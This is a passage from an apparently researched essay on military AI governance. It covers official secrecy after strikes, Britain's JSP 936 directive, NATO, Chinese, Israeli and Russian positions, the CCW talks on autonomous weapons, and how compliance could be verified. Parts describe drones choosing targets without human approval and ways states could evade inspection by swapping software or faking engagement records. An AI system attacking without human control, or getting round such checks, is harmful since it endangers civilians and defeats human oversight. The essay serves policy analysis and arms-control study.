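Journalists can't compel anyone to talk, yet most of what is public about Minab comes from them. They have corrected the Pentagon before. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon initially said the strike had stopped an Islamic State attack. It admitted its mistake after The New York Times and others had investigated, and later decided not to discipline anyone.

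### What secrecy removes

Some secrecy is justified. If an enemy learned that foil on a roof made the drone classify a target as an ambulance, or which confidence score triggered an attack, it could use that knowledge the next day. A report might also reveal how a spy or satellite obtained a photograph.

But the people who claim secrecy may be protecting themselves. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over the crash of an Air Force bomber that had been testing secret equipment. The government refused to hand over the accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted its claim of military secrecy without reading the document. When the report became public decades later, the families found evidence of poor maintenance and, in their view, no secrets that needed protecting. A later court refused to reopen the case.

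The Army's report on a different strike in the Iran war is a recent example of redaction. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes a report of nearly 400 pages, with more than 50 fully blanked out and many witnesses' names removed. In the readable parts, the Army concludes that it made "every effort" to prevent casualties and recommends no discipline.

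Some sworn statements in the same report contradict that conclusion, so readers can test an official finding even when the document is heavily redacted. The families still can't tell whether the missing pages would explain the contradiction. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that relatives were frustrated by a lack of accountability after private briefings. It also reports that a surviving officer had sent Congress a whistleblower complaint in November, alleging that senior officers had ignored warnings.

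For Minab, the Pentagon could publish the order of events, the age of the data, the checks that staff skipped, the rank and office of whoever approved the target, and any disciplinary action. It could withhold the satellite's capabilities and the software's exact thresholds. Investigators from outside Central Command with security clearances could check the withheld material against the logs and state publicly whether it supports the published conclusion.

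## Rules in other states and in international talks

The Pentagon publishes most of its rules, so outsiders can criticise them in detail. Other armed forces also have to decide who approves a system, who tests it and what people must do while it operates, but few publish their decisions. In the table below, "unknown" means that public evidence doesn't settle the question, although the state may well have a rule.

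| | Who approves | Who tests | Human role required | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Officials at a level set by the risk, up to ministers | Project teams, with a separate team to check trained models | "Context-appropriate" involvement | The main directive, but not individual approvals |
| NATO | Each member, for its own weapons | Mostly the members | Human responsibility, with no fixed role | Shared principles |
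| China | Unknown below the top command | Unknown | Human control, loosely defined | Diplomatic papers |
| Russia | Unknown below the defence ministry | Unknown | Human control, in a form each state chooses | Diplomatic papers |
| Israel | Unknown | Unknown | Human judgment, loosely defined | Diplomatic statements and accounts of a few systems |

### Britain's directive

The main British rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They cover more than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 because they apply to most military AI, not just weapons. A program that a headquarters uses to rank lorries as targets would need an ethical risk assessment in Britain, but the American directive exempts it.

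Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer makes sure that someone checks AI projects against the ministry's ethical principles, and that the risks are managed when a project trades ethics against military need. If a project moves from its developers to a front-line command, the command's officer must understand and accept the risk. An investigator would therefore know whom to ask. According to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation had appointed an officer by the time of the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). This does not show whether any of these officers has ever stopped a project.

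The directive has five risk levels. The organisation itself can approve projects with minor or moderate risks. Projects with major risks go to the ministry's central committees, and those with severe or critical risks go to its second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

The weak point is that officials rate the risk on the assumption that the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose the Army rates the valley drone's risk to ambulances as severe, then adds an operator who must approve each vehicle and lowers the rating to moderate, so the decision stays inside the Army. If the operator sees only the drone's own label, the Army has avoided outside scrutiny by assuming that a doubtful safeguard works. It would be safer to rate each project with and without its safeguards, and to send it to a higher authority if the lower rating depends on one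 person's attention.

The testing rules are more demanding. Developers must keep training data apart from the data a separate team uses to check the model. They must also show that the system behaves safely outside its intended conditions, and after an update they must retest old behaviour as well as new. But the people responsible for the risk decide how much evidence is enough. The ministry calls much of the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", and it tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

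If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the directive requires its users to withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Like NSPM-11, the directive doesn't specify who may order the withdrawal.

British policy requires "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout a system's life. A person doesn't have to approve each attack. Someone who draws the drone's boundary and sets its timer is involved, and the ministry could decide that this is enough for an empty valley. The ministry refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The public has not had access to the second part of the publication, which contains the method for assessing ethical risk, so outsiders can't tell how much involvement the ministry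 expects in a given context. "Context-appropriate" leaves almost as much open as the American "appropriate levels".

### Whether Britain will let AI choose targets

In early June 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. According to *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), a blog post that quotes the story, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, indicated that machines might make targeting decisions in exceptional circumstances. He also said he always insists on a human in the loop.

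The published policy did not require people to choose every target, so the ministry could allow some autonomous attacks without changing it. Making human involvement optional would be a much bigger step, because the directive always requires some.

The reports show only that ministers were considering a change. In a letter to staff on 10 June, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the UK Ministry of Defence promises to develop a legal and ethical framework for AI and to explore faster ways of evaluating models with the government's AI Security Institute. In the AI chapter of *The Defence Investment Plan*, the ministry promises new policies on dependable AI and responsible use. Neither the letter nor the chapter announces that machines may choose targets by themselves.

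The plan is clearer about spending. It sets aside more than £5 billion for autonomous systems by 2030, including up to 24 armed autonomous drones to fly with Apache helicopters. Britain is also developing Asgard, a system that uses AI to help find targets. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, argues that finding tanks on an open plain in an exercise is far easier than finding them in a city, and that fast decisions leave people approving targets without real scrutiny. The first point is sound, but the second depends on how long reviewers get for each target, which the published accounts don't reveal.

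### NATO and its members

NATO doesn't approve its members' weapons. In 2021 the alliance adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, including lawfulness, accountability, reliability and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. By late 2024 its review board for data and AI was working on a certification standard, according to the British directive. Certification could save members from repeating one another's checks, but two allies could follow the principles and still disagree about whether an operator must approve each shot.

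This matters in a coalition, for example when a British officer receives a target from an ally's software. The British directive requires the responsible officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, and warns that partners may use AI in ways that don't. In its June letter, the ministry asks the American government to help it get access to leading American models. The ministry may find it hard to refuse a model it has asked for, and harder to examine one if the supplier keeps the details secret.

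Other NATO countries are debating whether to relax their limits too, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

### China and Israel

China officially supports only a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese paper for the international talks in 2022 described an "unacceptable" weapon as one that is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its task, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to do more than people expected. If a weapon must have all these features to count, the ban would cover only weapons that hardly any army would want, and it would not cover the valley drone, because a timer stops it.

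China is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires it to review new weapons, but it has published little about how it does so. The Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body led by Xi Jinping, commands the armed forces. Political officers share authority with unit commanders.

Chinese Communist Party leaders may be reluctant to let software make important decisions, because a machine that acts by itself weakens their control. But software may also appeal to leaders who distrust their officers, and Chinese military newspapers have for years published complaints about officers who can't judge a situation or understand their superiors' intentions. The public evidence doesn't show which pressure is stronger.

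The evidence about what Chinese experts think of the technology is better. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) described strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human minds. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found many defence experts worried that AI wasn't trustworthy enough for war. Their doubts sound much like American ones. But journal articles don't show what a Chinese brigade may let its drones do.

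Israel also publishes less than Britain, and it isn't a party to Additional Protocol I. Its diplomats have argued that existing law is enough and that people should exercise judgment over the use of force. The unresolved dispute over Lavender shows how little can be learned from such statements about what reviewers actually do.

### Russia and the V2U drone

Russian diplomats also say that existing law is enough and that each state should decide what form human control takes. Russia has published no procedure as detailed as Directive 3000.09 for approving a particular autonomous weapon.

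The best-known evidence about Russian practice is the V2U, an attack drone used against Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published a description of its parts, including a small Chinese computer with an Nvidia processor that can run image-recognition software. The service said that the drone navigates by comparing pictures of the ground with stored images when satellite navigation fails, and that it can search for and select targets by itself.

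The computer and camera make that claim credible, but they don't prove it. The same parts would suit a drone that only homes in on a vehicle its operator has chosen, which would be semi-autonomous under the American definitions. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the drone's software and settings, or records of a flight on which it chose a target with no link to an operator. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising a Russian threat, although its specialists have had access to wreckage that few others have seen.

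It is fairly well established that Russia has fielded drones with the hardware for autonomous attack. It is not known how often they choose their own targets, or how often they choose correctly. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose targets when Russian jamming interferes, so both sides face pressure towards autonomy. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

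### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

From 2024 to 2026, an expert group drafted elements of a possible agreement with two tiers. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with the law of war, for example because users can't limit their effects. The second would permit other autonomous weapons but regulate them, for example by limiting their targets and where and how long they operate. The valley drone would probably belong in the second tier, but it might belong in the first if its users couldn't keep it inside the valley.

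The first tier would ban weapons that can't be used lawfully, which are already unlawful. An explicit ban could still help by making states agree on which weapons it covers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a broader ban that covers all unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those that directly target people. In consultations early in 2026, some participants complained that the draft no longer included agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

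Support for negotiations grew quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports that 42 states issued a joint statement in September 2025 calling for negotiations based on the draft and saying they were ready to begin. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are barely more than half of the convention's parties, and the consensus rule requires all of them to agree.

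The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The group was able to agree partly because the text left its own legal status open. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the text was not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the deal, so campaigners at first could not quote it when they had to judge it.

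### The November conference

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked the convention's review conference to start negotiations on a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a blog post relaying The Guardian, reports that they wanted to finish within a year. An all-night session ended without agreement shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November.

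The conference instead gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate asks states to "elaborate" an instrument, which commits them to drafting one without requiring them to follow it.

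Accounts differ on who was to blame for the UN talks ending without a binding agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* also names Israel as an opponent. These accounts are compatible, since several governments opposed a binding treaty and Russia may have been the one that refused to give way at the end.

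The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Nakamitsu is right that the talks have moved from discussing the problem to drafting a response, but the states that objected in November can object again in 2028.

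The supporters could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as other groups of states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get stronger rules that way. The treaty wouldn't bind a state that refused to join, though it might make such weapons harder to sell and give allies a reason to keep them out of joint operations.

### Judgment, responsibility and control

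The United States has long resisted "meaningful human control" as a legal standard. In its submissions to the talks, it has argued that the law of war doesn't require control as such, and that machines should carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It prefers to ask whether people used appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the result.

There is a good argument for this. An operator can have a lot of control over a weapon and still exercise little judgment, so commanders could satisfy a badly written rule about control by adding more buttons.

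However, judgment before a launch covers only what the commander could foresee. If an unexpected ceasefire follows the launch, stopping the attack takes a working link to the weapon or a short timer. Responsibility doesn't fill this gap, because it mostly matters after people have died, and the Minab inquiry shows how long establishing it can take.

A treaty could require both judgment and control by setting what a commander must know at launch, and how long and how far the weapon may then operate before a person has to check again. The second-tier limits on time and area meet much of both requirements without settling whether "judgment" or "control" is the better term.

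### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors can count missiles or look for banned chemicals, but they can't tell how autonomous a drone is by looking at it. An engineer may be able to change one setting so that a drone that needed approval for every attack no longer needs any. A radio on board doesn't prove that an operator uses it, and the processor in a V2U drone also has peaceful uses.

Inspectors could examine a weapon's software, but few states would allow this because the code might reveal how to fool the weapon. Even if a state agreed, the inspectors would need to know that its drones in the field ran the version they had seen. They could check this by comparing hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. In practice, any change to a file produces a different hash. Matching hashes would show that a drone held the approved software during the visit, but its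 owner could replace the software the next day.

Hashes may be more useful for checking attacks afterwards. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who both worked on arms control, proposed that states keep sealed records of each engagement. It could work like this:

1. The state records the sensor pictures, the order and the operator's approval for each attack.
2. It calculates a hash of the record and promptly sends only the hash to a treaty body, which learns nothing secret from it.
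3. If someone disputes the attack later, the state gives cleared inspectors the full record.
4. The inspectors recalculate the hash. If it doesn't match, somebody has changed the record.

This would stop a state from inventing an approval after a scandal, but not from faking the record at the time or withholding the hash for an attack it wanted to hide. It also can't show whether the operator thought about the target or just pressed the button.

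Outsiders could sometimes tell from the pace of an attack that people didn't approve each target. Five operators who need 20 seconds for each approval can approve 15 targets a minute. If 200 drones hit 200 moving vehicles in one minute, those operators can't have approved each one as it appeared. This inference fails if the vehicles were parked and people had chosen them in advance. Observers would also have to know how many operators there were.

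Under a treaty, states could verify records and procedures better than they could verify the absence of autonomous software. This is a serious weakness if a state fears a surprise attack by a rival that has cheated. It matters less for rules meant mainly to protect civilians, because a state can gain from following those even when others don't. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons' ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, but an army gives up little by doing without those lasers. Giving up autonomy can be a greater loss, because a jammed drone may be useless without it.

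### Whether restraint cedes advantage

In its June letter, the British ministry warns that Britain will "cede advantage" to its adversaries if it doesn't adopt AI faster than they do. An official quoted by Semafor argued against human approval more bluntly, saying "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Britain's strategic defence review of 2025 likewise predicted that competitors were unlikely to keep to common ethical standards. The Conversation's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* (2025) replies that this may be true but doesn't justify lower standards in Britain, since ethics is also "about who we are".

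That reply won't persuade a commander who is losing drones to jamming. Suppose the enemy cuts the link to 70 of 100 drones. If an operator must approve every attack, only 30 can attack. If all 100 may choose their own targets and the software chooses correctly four times in five, about 80 will attack enemy lorries and 20 will attack something else. Even if operators would have made no mistakes with the 30 drones still linked to them, drones that choose their own targets destroy 50 more enemy lorries.

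The other 20 drones may hit their own side. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed vehicles, so software that recognises a tank by its shape may not distinguish one side's tanks from the other's. A drone that attacks its own side kills soldiers, and the survivors may stop using it, as the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing in 2003. The British directive likewise argues that responsible development produces "more robust, reliable, and effective" systems.

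An arms race is a poor reason to abandon tests, records or limits on where a drone may fly, because an army needs most of these to know whether its weapons work. It is a better reason to reconsider requiring a live link for every attack, at least where no civilians live. Governments under pressure may not distinguish between these two kinds of rule. So far, there is evidence that British officials want looser rules, but not that any published rule has changed.

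The reply about unreliable weapons applies only to the people an army already wants to protect. Engineers could fit every friendly vehicle with a beacon that signals the drone not to attack. The drone would then be safe for its own side, but the baker's lorry and the ambulance would be in as much danger as before.
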